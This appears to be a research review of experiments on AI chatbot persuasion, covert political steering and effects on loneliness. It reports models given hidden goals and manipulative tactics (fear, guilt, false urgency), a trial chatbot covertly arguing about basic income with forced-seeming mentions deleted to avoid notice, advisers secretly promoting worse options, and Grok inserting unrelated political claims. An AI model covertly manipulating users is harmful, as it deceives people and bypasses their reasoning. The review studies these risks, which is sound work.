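Facts seem to persuade voters about candidates as well as policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin and colleagues report experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Akbulut and colleagues, these experiments found that AI effectively persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

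### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could also persuade people to do something that takes more effort than moving a slider on a survey. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, chatbots built on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to another website, entered their name and email address, accepted updates from the organisation behind the petition, and clicked to sign. The comparison group talked to a chatbot about a neutral subject.

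The conversations lasted about seven minutes. They increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, which is roughly one extra signer for every five conversations. The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave the organisation an average of 8p more of their bonus. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep their donation with it when the researchers offered them another charity.

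The team reviewed other petition experiments and found that the effects in its own were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. The comparison is rough because the studies varied widely and canvassers first have to get people to open the door.

The conversations that changed opinions the most did not get the most signatures. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the most effective at increasing support for the petition, but it increased signing the least (16.2 percentage points). Combining all the strategies increased signing the most (23.7), followed by helping people plan how they would act (21.2). The team found no significant correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment (0.05) or across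 the eight strategies in the second (0.18).

These correlations are imprecise because they rest on so few data points. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a moderate relationship remains possible. All the strategies also had broadly similar effects on signing, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The information strategy ranked differently on the two outcomes in both experiments, which is probably better evidence that the outcomes diverge.

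One possible explanation, from an exploratory analysis, is that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Supporters don't need more facts, but may need a prompt to act. Trials that measure only opinions could therefore miss much of what a campaign would want from a chatbot, which is getting its existing supporters to act. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and these results don't show that a chatbot could get people to do something more demanding.

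### Google DeepMind's manipulation trials

The trials so far measure whether a chatbot persuades people, but not whether it does so fairly. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They consider the attempt itself harmful because it doesn't respect the person's right to think for themselves, and they say a successful attempt may also lead the person to a decision that is bad for them. They therefore separately measured how often the model tried to manipulate people and how often people changed their minds.

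The team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants were assigned to each of three conditions:

- **Goal and tactics.** Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to support a policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics to achieve it.
- **Goal only.** The model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
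- **Cards.** Participants had no chatbot and turned over information cards that favoured one side.

Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, read the cards or exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the chatbot, and then rated their opinion again. If they started on the chatbot's side or exactly in the middle, the team recorded whether their view became stronger. If they started on the other side, the team recorded whether they crossed the midpoint. These measures show how many people moved but not how far.

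Participants then had two chances to act on their view. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3. In finance, they had divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could now ask to see a financial adviser and stake a real bonus on their choice. In health, they had chosen between two supplements, one stronger but with more side effects, and could ask for professional advice or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. (The team had invented the organisations, funds and supplements.)

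The team reports the effects as odds ratios. Suppose 30 out of 100 people sign after reading the cards and 40 out of 100 sign after talking to a chatbot. The odds of signing are 30/70 = 0.43 in the first group and 40/60 = 0.67 in the second, so the odds ratio is 0.67/0.43, or about 1.6. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The table shows where the groups differed significantly.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
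|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view became stronger | Both chatbots beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and tactics beat goal only | Goal only did worse than the cards |
| View flipped | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Tactics beat goal only and the cards |
| Signed petition or sought advice | Both beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Committed money | No clear difference | Both beat the cards | No clear difference |

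The chatbots were most effective in finance and least effective in health, though people aren't necessarily harder to manipulate about their health. The health cards that the chatbot was compared with were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the team presented them as reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable, which the team thinks may be due to Gemini's safeguards on medical topics. In finance, some of the effect may have been benign, since a conversation could have helped people understand the funds.

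To measure attempts at manipulation, the team had another language model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, turning people against another group, false promises, pressure to conform, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perceptions. The team tested the checker against 5,401 judgements by crowd workers, experts and its own researchers. The goal-only model still used at least one tactic in 8.8% of its replies, compared with 30.3% for the model with instructions, so a developer or customer who only tells a model to win people over may get some manipulation too.

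But more manipulation did not reliably produce more persuasion. In the policy experiments, the model instructed to manipulate used these tactics in more than three times as many replies as the other model, yet did no better on any of the four outcomes. It did better on one outcome in finance and one in health, where the team did not measure how often the tactics appeared.

The team could have missed a difference of several percentage points, because the nine experiments averaged about 1,100 people per condition for each topic and each opinion measure used only some of them. The comparison is also harder to interpret because the instructions differed in more than one way, with only the goal-only model told not to deceive people.

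The team then looked at individual tactics. Conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds or get them to act. Those that turned people against another group, or made them doubt their surroundings, were more likely to change minds. However, the team did not randomly assign tactics to conversations. A model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the tactic and its failure. The team also did not correct for the number of correlations it tested, so these results are best treated as leads for future trials.

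The US and UK were often similar, with no significant difference in 9 of 14 comparisons, while India differed from both on almost every measure. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen their views but more likely to sign, seek advice or commit money. This fits the British finding that opinions and actions can diverge. However, these tests compared how often people in each country shifted their views or acted, without subtracting how often they did so with the cards alone, so they don't show where the chatbot itself made the most difference. Indian participants may simply have been more willing to sign petitions, for example.

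### The effect of a conversation that has to happen

All these trials estimate how much a persuasive conversation changes people once it takes place. The effect on everyone who uses a chatbot also depends on how many of them would have such a conversation:

average effect on all users = share who have the conversation × effect on those who have it.

If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only 2% of users ever have one, the average user moves by 0.2 points.

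Survey experiments provide very little evidence about the first number. Participants in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that people find these conversations engaging once they have started. But these participants had already signed up for a paid survey. In their work on petitions, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to using AI to mobilise people may be getting them to engage at all, and that the choice of rhetorical technique matters less.

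The second number could also be different in everyday life. Velez and colleagues point out that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change. But participants in a survey experiment usually talk once to a chatbot they have never used before. An assistant that someone has trusted for a year, and that returns to a subject every week, might be more persuasive than any of the chatbots in these trials.

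Trials with assigned conversations are most useful for studying conversations that would happen anyway, such as when someone asks a chatbot how to vote or a campaign builds a chatbot to answer voters' questions. They also allow fair comparisons between models, since every model gets the same opportunity to persuade.

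## Persuasion hidden in everyday use

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A company could try to influence its users more quietly by having its chatbot add a sentence or two favouring one side whenever the subject was relevant. Velez and colleagues designed their basic income trial to measure how much such a chatbot would change people's views. Because it was a field experiment, they could also measure how often people encountered the argument.

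### How the trial worked

In the summer of 2026 the team emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them enrolled. They could use a chatbot service that resembled ChatGPT, with web search, voice conversations and a phone app. People who already used another AI could ask it for a summary of their preferences to give to the new chatbot. For about four weeks the team paid participants to do small tasks on the service, such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose slightly over that period, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

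The team then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. It put 1,422 in the covert group for the next eight weeks, gave 1,106 an ordinary chatbot, and gave the other 632 an ordinary chatbot until the one open conversation at the end.

In the covert group, the chatbot's system prompt told it to watch for conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. It could then mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences arguing against the user's earlier view of the policy, at most once per conversation. For the few users who had been neutral, the side it argued was chosen at random. A second model looked for mentions that seemed forced, and if one appeared in the last paragraph of a reply, the service deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

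The team chose basic income because they expected views on it to be easy to change. American politicians have said little about it, which leaves many voters without a firm opinion. The topic also fits into everyday conversations about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the policy. A non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to job losses from AI.

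At the end of the eight weeks, participants answered three questions about basic income, talked briefly with a chatbot inside the survey, and answered the questions again. In the third group, the chatbot argued openly against each participant's view. Everyone else talked with it about something unrelated, such as their impressions of autumn.

### What changed

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
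|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no version of one question (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the argument, per conversation (words) | 54 | 212 |

For the yes-or-no figures, the team treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment like a ballot proposal, counting support as a yes and neutral or opposed answers as a no. The interval for covert argument is −1.6 to 3.7 points, which includes zero, and the interval for the open conversation is 16.9 to 24.9 points.

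The covert arguments did not seem to have a cumulative effect either. Participants answered one of the three questions every week, and the team could not detect a difference between the groups in any of the seven weekly surveys.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

The team had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page. They did this for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, the share had risen to 60%. The team estimates that it would have taken another 11 weeks to reach as many people without the changes.

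This scarcity was partly due to how seldom the covert chatbot raised basic income. A classifier rated about 18 conversations per participant as ones where the topic could have come up, and the chatbot mentioned it in only 11% of them. A company willing to use more of those openings could have reached more people, but with a greater risk that users would notice.

Among people who heard the chatbot argue its side, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 SD (0.034 divided by the 51-percentage-point rise in the share who heard it), with an interval from 0 to 0.136. This estimate needs two assumptions. The first, the exclusion restriction, is that being in the covert group changed opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. Some mentions of basic income were too balanced to count as arguments, and if those also moved people towards the chatbot's side, 0.07 is too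 high. The second, monotonicity, is that nobody heard the argument only because they were not in the covert group. This is a safe assumption here because fewer than 1% of the people with an ordinary chatbot heard it argue the side in question.

The covert arguments must have been weaker when they reached people, as well as rarer. If rarity explained the whole gap, people who heard the covert argument would have moved as far as people who had the open conversation. The overall effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD, five times what the team found.

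Their brevity is a likely reason. People who heard the chatbot argue its side did so in fewer than three conversations on average, or about 150 words over eight weeks. The single open conversation contained more argument than that.

Secrecy doesn't seem to prevent persuasion. During the first weeks on the service, the team had run a pilot in which the chatbot had confidential instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The team paid participants to discuss social media with it. Participants' opinions moved 0.17 SD towards the chatbot's side, though nobody had told them it had one. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was close to zero after nine.

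Fading may explain more of the gap in the main trial. People answered the final questions minutes after the open conversation, but the covert arguments could have come weeks earlier. Among participants who had an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 SD, twice the general figure. This is only suggestive, because these people selected themselves by what they talked about. In the British political trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the immediate effect remained a month later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.14 SD after a month. That is still four times the overall effect of the covert chatbot, but only twice the estimate for people who heard its argument.

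The team had planned another survey four weeks later that would have tested this, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The tenfold gap was therefore measured at only one point in time, and the lasting difference could be much smaller.

The team also tested whether the views of people with more exposure shifted more. They used conversations from before the trial to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to argue its side. The top third went on to hear that side in 1.87 conversations on average and the bottom third in 0.78, but the top third's views shifted no more. This test could easily have missed a real difference, because if every conversation had the same effect, the top third would have shifted only about 0.03 SD more, which is well within the margin of error.

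### What it cost the operator

Compared with people who had an ordinary chatbot, the covert group agreed more strongly that the service was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). This loss of goodwill was about three times as large, in standard deviations, as the change in opinion.

It is less clear that a company would lose many customers this way. The covert group trusted the service as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, although being paid for ten conversations a week gave them a reason to stay. The differences in perceived bias and willingness to continue were only just statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of questions.

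If the chatbot argued more forcefully, users would probably notice the persuasion more and like its replies less. Participants rated the open conversation 1.55 SD higher than the unrelated one on how much the chatbot tried to persuade them. The team also took 437 messages that the covert chatbot had answered with a mention of basic income, and had a model write a new reply to each under the open instruction. Software that predicts which replies users prefer scored the covert version higher in 67% of the pairs.

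However, people don't always mind advice that has a hidden purpose. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a trial by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. They raised the odds of people preferring a worse option five- to eightfold, and at least three-quarters of the people who used them still called them helpful. This was a survey experiment, so it doesn't show how often such conversations happen. But the participants were already asking about the decision that these advisers were told to influence, so the advisers didn't need to change the subject.

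### How often people raise politics

The danger from a biased chatbot therefore depends partly on how often people ask about politics unprompted. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data Anthropic released on conversations in the spring. Zu's *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies 4.3 million conversations from three public collections, whose users are not a representative sample.

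| Conversations | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, US, April and May 2026 | Politics as the main topic | about 0.5% |
| Claude, US, late September 2026 | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Claude, US, Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
| | Elections or voting | over 5% |
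| Public collections, 2023–2025 | Government, law, policy or public affairs | 3.9% |
| Basic income trial, August and September 2026 | The midterm elections | 0.7% |

Much of the variation comes from differing definitions of "political". Zu, for example, counts a request for help with a complaint to a government agency. In the political conversations in that data, people ask for information, drafts or help with documents far more often than they state an opinion. In the spring data, Free Systems found that only 3% of political conversations with Claude ended in advice or a recommendation.

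People also talk to chatbots about politics more when a vote is near. Conversations about elections and voting were about ten times as common on Election Day as they had been in late September. Free Systems compared states that held a primary in May with states that voted later, and estimates that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. Averages over a quiet month therefore understate how often people consult chatbots about politics when they are about to vote.

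A small share of conversations can also reach a large share of people. In the basic income trial, the covert chatbot raised the policy in 3.4% of conversations, but these involved 60% of participants within eight weeks. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on the question, and even 8% represents millions of voters.

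People are most open to influence when they know little about a choice and ask for help with it. Anthropic found that requests for help choosing were much more common in low-profile contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. Voters in these contests have few other sources to check the answer against.

There is some evidence that chatbots affect choices in such conversations. Researchers at Stanford built an AI voter guide on non-partisan data and tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that people who used the guide chose candidates closer to their own policy views than people who used their preferred source of election information. They also became more eager to vote and less hostile to the other party. These are good outcomes, but a guide with a hidden preference could mislead people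 in the same kind of conversation. Because the researchers assigned people to use the guide, this trial also doesn't show how many would have used it unprompted.

### Whether survey experiments overstate the danger

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that nobody has found the strong effects seen in studies out in the real world. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a successful covert campaign would be hard to notice, and a shift of one percentage point would be almost impossible to detect in an election result.

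The trial is good evidence of what happens when a company quietly adds a restrained instruction on a single issue. In some ways it made persuasion easier than usual. The team chose an issue on which few people have firm views, paid participants to keep using the chatbot and added features that encouraged them to talk about the economy. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

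In other ways a determined company could do better:

- It could train the model to persuade. The team only changed the instructions, whereas selecting the most persuasive replies added to the effect in the British trials.
- It could have its chatbot draw on biased sources when it searches the web, so that the slant appears in the evidence as well as in the comments.
- It would have users who had relied on the product for years and who, unlike the trial's participants, had no warning that they might meet persuasive material. People who trusted the service beforehand moved by 0.060 SD and others by 0.021, although this difference could easily be due to chance.
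- It would push everyone in the direction it preferred. The 0.034 figure averages over arguments for and against basic income, and people who heard the case for it moved further (0.057 against 0.022), probably because the chatbot found that case easier to work into a conversation.

A company could also tilt its chatbot's answers to the left or right on every subject, which would give it many more opportunities to persuade users. Velez and colleagues reply that this would be easier to catch, because outsiders could ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and see whether its answers changed.

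Such audits would need real people's accounts as well as new ones, since chatbots increasingly adapt to the user. Just before the midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same election questions with the chatbot's memory of them switched on and off. In preliminary results, switching it on moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT almost never recommended a vote outright (2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote), and the slant came from what the answers emphasised. The effect is small, and the project measured answers rather than beliefs. But an auditor using a new account would have missed the slant, and could also miss a chatbot that argued against whatever each user already thought.

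Campaigns can also pay for people's attention. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues estimate, as Simon reports, that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. If that is right, the difficulty of getting people into a political conversation makes AI persuasion more expensive but does not rule it out.

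Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even an effect as small as the one in the trial could matter in a close election. Suppose four million people vote in a state and a million of them use the same chatbot, which covertly favours one candidate. Half of those users initially prefer the opponent. If 1% of that half switch, the candidate gains 5,000 votes and the opponent loses 5,000, which changes the margin by a quarter of a percentage point. The trial does not establish whether the true figure would be 1%, since its interval on the yes-or-no question runs from slightly below zero to almost 4%.

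## Effects on loneliness and wellbeing

A chatbot can affect its users even if nobody has given it a hidden purpose. Someone who talks to one every evening might feel less alone, or might gradually stop calling their friends. Researchers have looked for these effects by giving people a chatbot, by changing how the chatbot behaves, and by taking AI away from people who already use it.

### Giving people a chatbot

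The best-supported benefit is a short-lived reduction in loneliness. In the fifteen-minute trial by De Freitas and colleagues, a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as another person did. Rating loneliness before a conversation might prompt people to report an improvement afterwards, so in a further experiment the team asked for ratings only at the end, and the benefit still appeared. In another, they compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a chatbot limited to a few basic tasks. The companion's advantage seemed to come mainly from making people feel heard, and less from how competently it held a conversation. Participants also underestimated how much a chatbot would help them.

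The team's week-long trial tested whether this relief lasts. According to a review by De Freitas (2026), *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, daily sessions kept helping people throughout the week, but the benefits did not accumulate. Such relief may do little for a person's overall loneliness. If the 6.8-point relief from the fifteen-minute trial lasted an hour and someone used the chatbot once a day, their average loneliness over sixteen waking hours would fall by about 0.4 points.

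This may be why longer trials, which mostly ask how lonely people are in general, have found smaller effects. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference between Replika and word games. Among their participants, people with a stronger desire for social connection saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends. The researchers suggest that seeing a chatbot as human allows it to influence a person's other relationships. But they didn't randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed, so it may be that people who readily see a mind in a chatbot also readily credit it with changes in their lives.

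In the Canadian student trial, only texting another student reduced loneliness. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, told UBC that the team had expected their supportive chatbot, Sam, to help about as much. According to PsyPost, students in the human pairs had to send at least one meaningful message a day, and those in the diary group wrote one sentence about their day each evening. The trial found no greater reduction in loneliness with Sam than with the diary task, which takes about a minute, but it was small enough to miss a benefit of 0.2 SD.

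De Freitas raises two objections to this trial. The student pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting could explain why the human partners did so well, but not why Sam did no better than the diary. A lack of memory could explain Sam's result, because a companion that forgets earlier conversations is less like a friend. De Freitas also suggests that a fellow student may offer something no chatbot can, such as an introduction to other people, which could be most of the benefit for a student who has just arrived at university.

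He also cites a six-week trial with a better result, again among students. Those given a companion app designed for wellbeing became less lonely, felt better in general and felt more connected to their university than those given no app. The two trials differ in the chatbot, the length and the comparison group, any of which could account for the different results. Students without an app had no daily task, no reason to reflect on their day and no sign that anyone was trying to help them.

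Many people go to a chatbot for advice rather than company. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, with 2,302 participants representative of the UK population. Some had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, and 75% of them later said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the figure was 60% when the problem was severe and the recommendation high-stakes. Two weeks later, the people given advice had no better wellbeing than those who had only chatted casually with the AI.

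The 75% figure is not a treatment effect, because some people were probably going to do what the chatbot recommended anyway, such as go to bed earlier or talk to their manager, and others may have said they followed the advice when they hadn't. People also don't accept whatever an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. Everyone in the British trial talked to an AI, so the result on wellbeing shows only that advice had no lasting benefit beyond that of a casual chat. A single conversation about one problem is unlikely to change someone's general wellbeing two weeks later.

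The largest lasting benefits in these trials came from Therabot, a chatbot built to provide therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 American adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them access to Therabot for four weeks, with staff monitoring the conversations, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among the people with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. The effect was therefore 3.5 points, and it was about the same after eight weeks.

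A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat. People on it know they aren't being treated yet, and some may put off looking for other help because they expect treatment later. The trial is good evidence that Therabot is better than waiting, but it doesn't show whether Therabot is better than ChatGPT, a self-help book or a weekly phone call from a volunteer. Its participants also had clinical symptoms, so they had more room to improve than most people in the other trials.

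The table arranges the results by what the researchers compared the chatbot with.

| Comparison | Trial | Length | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Less lonely at that moment |
| Nothing | Student wellbeing app | 6 weeks | Less lonely, better wellbeing |
| Waiting list | Heinz and colleagues | 4 weeks | Fewer symptoms |
| YouTube | De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Less lonely at that moment |
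| Word games | Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | No clear difference in social health |
| One-sentence diary | Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | No clear difference in loneliness |
| Casual chat with AI | Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation | No lasting difference in wellbeing |
| Another student | Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Worse |

Chatbots had lasting benefits only in comparisons with nothing or a waiting list, so any regular activity might have helped as much. The chatbots' design could also explain the results, because both of those with lasting benefits were designed to improve mental health, and Replika and Sam were not, at least not in the same way. A trial that compared Therabot with a daily diary would help separate these explanations.

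### Varying the chatbot, and a mistake in the analysis

The best-known trial in this area is a four-week study of ChatGPT by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 participants to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers measured participants' loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

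Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) have published two different accounts of their results. In the first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, released in March 2025, they reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, although the advantage shrank among heavy users. The abstract of the current version, revised that October and retitled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reads: "No significant effects were detected from experimental conditions".

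The participants were the same in both versions, but the analysis changed. In March, the team adjusted for each person's daily time using the chatbot, in effect comparing people in different groups who used it for the same amount of time. The main analysis in the revised version does not make this adjustment.

Adjusting for something researchers measured before the trial, such as age or initial loneliness, is safe and often useful, because the assignment cannot have changed it. But the assignment did change daily use, which averaged 4.35 minutes for people with text and 5.56 and 6.16 minutes for people with the two voices.

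An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that voice has no effect on loneliness at all. Two hundred people begin with a loneliness score of 20, and chance gives half of them text and half of them voice. In each group, 50 people have a bad month for unrelated reasons and end with a score of 24, while the other 50 have a good month and end with 16. People talk to the chatbot more when they are having a bad month, and everyone talks more when they have voice. So the heavy users of text are 30 people having a bad month and 10 having a good one, and the heavy users of voice are 45 and 30. Their average scores at the end are:

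| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 22.0 (40 people) | 20.8 (75 people) |
| Light users | 18.7 (60 people) | 17.6 (25 people) |
| Everyone | 20.0 (100 people) | 20.0 (100 people) |

In the example, voice looks more than a point better than text among both heavy and light users, even though it had no effect. Someone who types to a chatbot for a long time is probably having a bad month, whereas someone who talks to one for a long time may just enjoy the voice. Comparing people with similar usage therefore undoes the randomisation, which made the full groups alike but not their heavy users. Adjusting for initial loneliness would not help, because everyone started at 20.

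The adjustment can also hide a real effect. If voice did make people lonelier by getting them to spend more time with the chatbot, comparing only people who spent equal time with it would remove that harm from the results. The valid comparison is between everyone assigned to voice and everyone assigned to text, which gives the intention-to-treat effect in the bottom row. Preregistration alone does not prevent the mistake, since researchers can preregister the wrong adjustment.

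The revised result does not prove that voice and text are equally good for people, because with about 327 people in each of the three modes, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 SD. Participants also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. Kirk and colleagues' larger trial, which varied friendliness instead of voice, puts a much tighter limit on any difference in emotional health.

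### Did heavier use make people lonelier?

Most news coverage of the trial focused on a different finding, that people who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". The pattern remains in the revised version, but it is only a correlation, because people chose how long to talk to it.

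The team accounted for how lonely people were at the start. This only partly deals with people who were already lonely when they signed up, because an eight-question survey measures loneliness imperfectly. It does not deal with people who lost a job or broke up with a partner in the second week and then turned to ChatGPT.

Randomly assigning people to voice provides a rough check on whether heavier use makes people lonelier. It increased daily use by 28% for one voice and 42% for the other, and because the assignment was random, participants' state of mind doesn't explain the increase. If each extra minute made people lonelier, the voice groups should have ended up lonelier than the text group, and the team found no significant difference. However, the increase was less than two minutes a day, too little to show much, and voice might have had a benefit of its own that cancelled out some harm.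 A proper test would randomly assign people to use a chatbot for different amounts of time.

### Taking AI away

Zhao and colleagues came close to such a test by having people give up AI for two weeks or one day. They report the following effects over the two weeks.

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
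| In-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | No |
| Emotional state and general wellbeing | Not clearly different | No |

For loneliness, the p-value implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. In the daily reports, the gap in how many people participants interacted with widened over the two weeks.

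These participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not as a friend. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3% of the conversations the team collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The team's explanation is that AI replaces the small requests that used to bring people together. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, but only about 8% of the comments mentioned turning to other people for help or company that AI would otherwise have provided. About as many (9%) credited more free time or fewer distractions, which people might also get from giving up television. 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, about as many as reported an improvement.

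The team tested its explanation by checking whether social contact after one week accounted for the fall in loneliness by the end. Contact appeared to account for some of the fall, but the researchers had randomised only access to AI. As with chatbot minutes in the MIT trial, this leaves room for other explanations, since people who socialised more in the first week may have been having a better fortnight for other reasons. Randomisation therefore supports the finding that in-person contact increased, but not the claim that this contact reduced loneliness.

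There are several reasons to be cautious about the main result.

Self-selection limits whom the finding applies to. The team screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and only 1,250 met all the conditions, which included accepting the payment offered for going without AI. The people who refused might have gained the most from a break, or they might have had good reasons not to take one, such as a disability that makes AI hard to do without. The results from those who agreed are only weak evidence of how those who refused would have responded. Loneliness fell further among people with older accounts, but the effect did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day.

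Payment is a problem because people on the longer break could earn a much larger bonus. Expecting more money might cheer people up or encourage them to go out, and finishing a paid challenge is satisfying. If payment were the whole explanation, people's emotional state should have improved too, but the team found no clear improvement. Payment also gave people a reason to hide any chatbot use during the break, and the browser extension could have missed a chatbot other than ChatGPT on someone's phone. Undetected use would make the effect of a full break look smaller than it is.

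The lack of blinding is harder to dismiss. Participants knew how long they had to go without AI, and many people expect a break from technology to bring them closer to others. Participants reported both their own loneliness and their own social contact, so neither result is an independent check on the other. A belief that AI keeps people apart would produce the pattern in the table, whereas a general wish to please the researchers would probably have raised ratings of mood and wellbeing as well. A similar bias may have affected participants' reports of using less AI after the trial, which their ChatGPT records did not clearly confirm.

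The team surveyed 442 participants again two weeks after the longer break ended. Those who had taken it were still less lonely, by 0.16 SD, and also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. The interval for loneliness runs from about 0.03 to 0.30, so there is no good evidence that the effect had grown. It is surprising that the effect lasted if people had gone back to using ChatGPT as much as before. Perhaps they kept up the contacts they had made, or their answers reflected pride in having managed without AI.

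Zhao and colleagues also departed from their preregistered plan to compare the first and last surveys. They based their main results on all the surveys, which makes better use of the data. A comparison of the final scores gave similar estimates. The change would matter little for a large effect, but with a p-value of 0.03 it is another reason for a second trial. A useful one would pay the comparison group the same amount to give up something else for two weeks, such as video streaming, so that both groups would gain free time and a sense of achievement but only one would lose AI.

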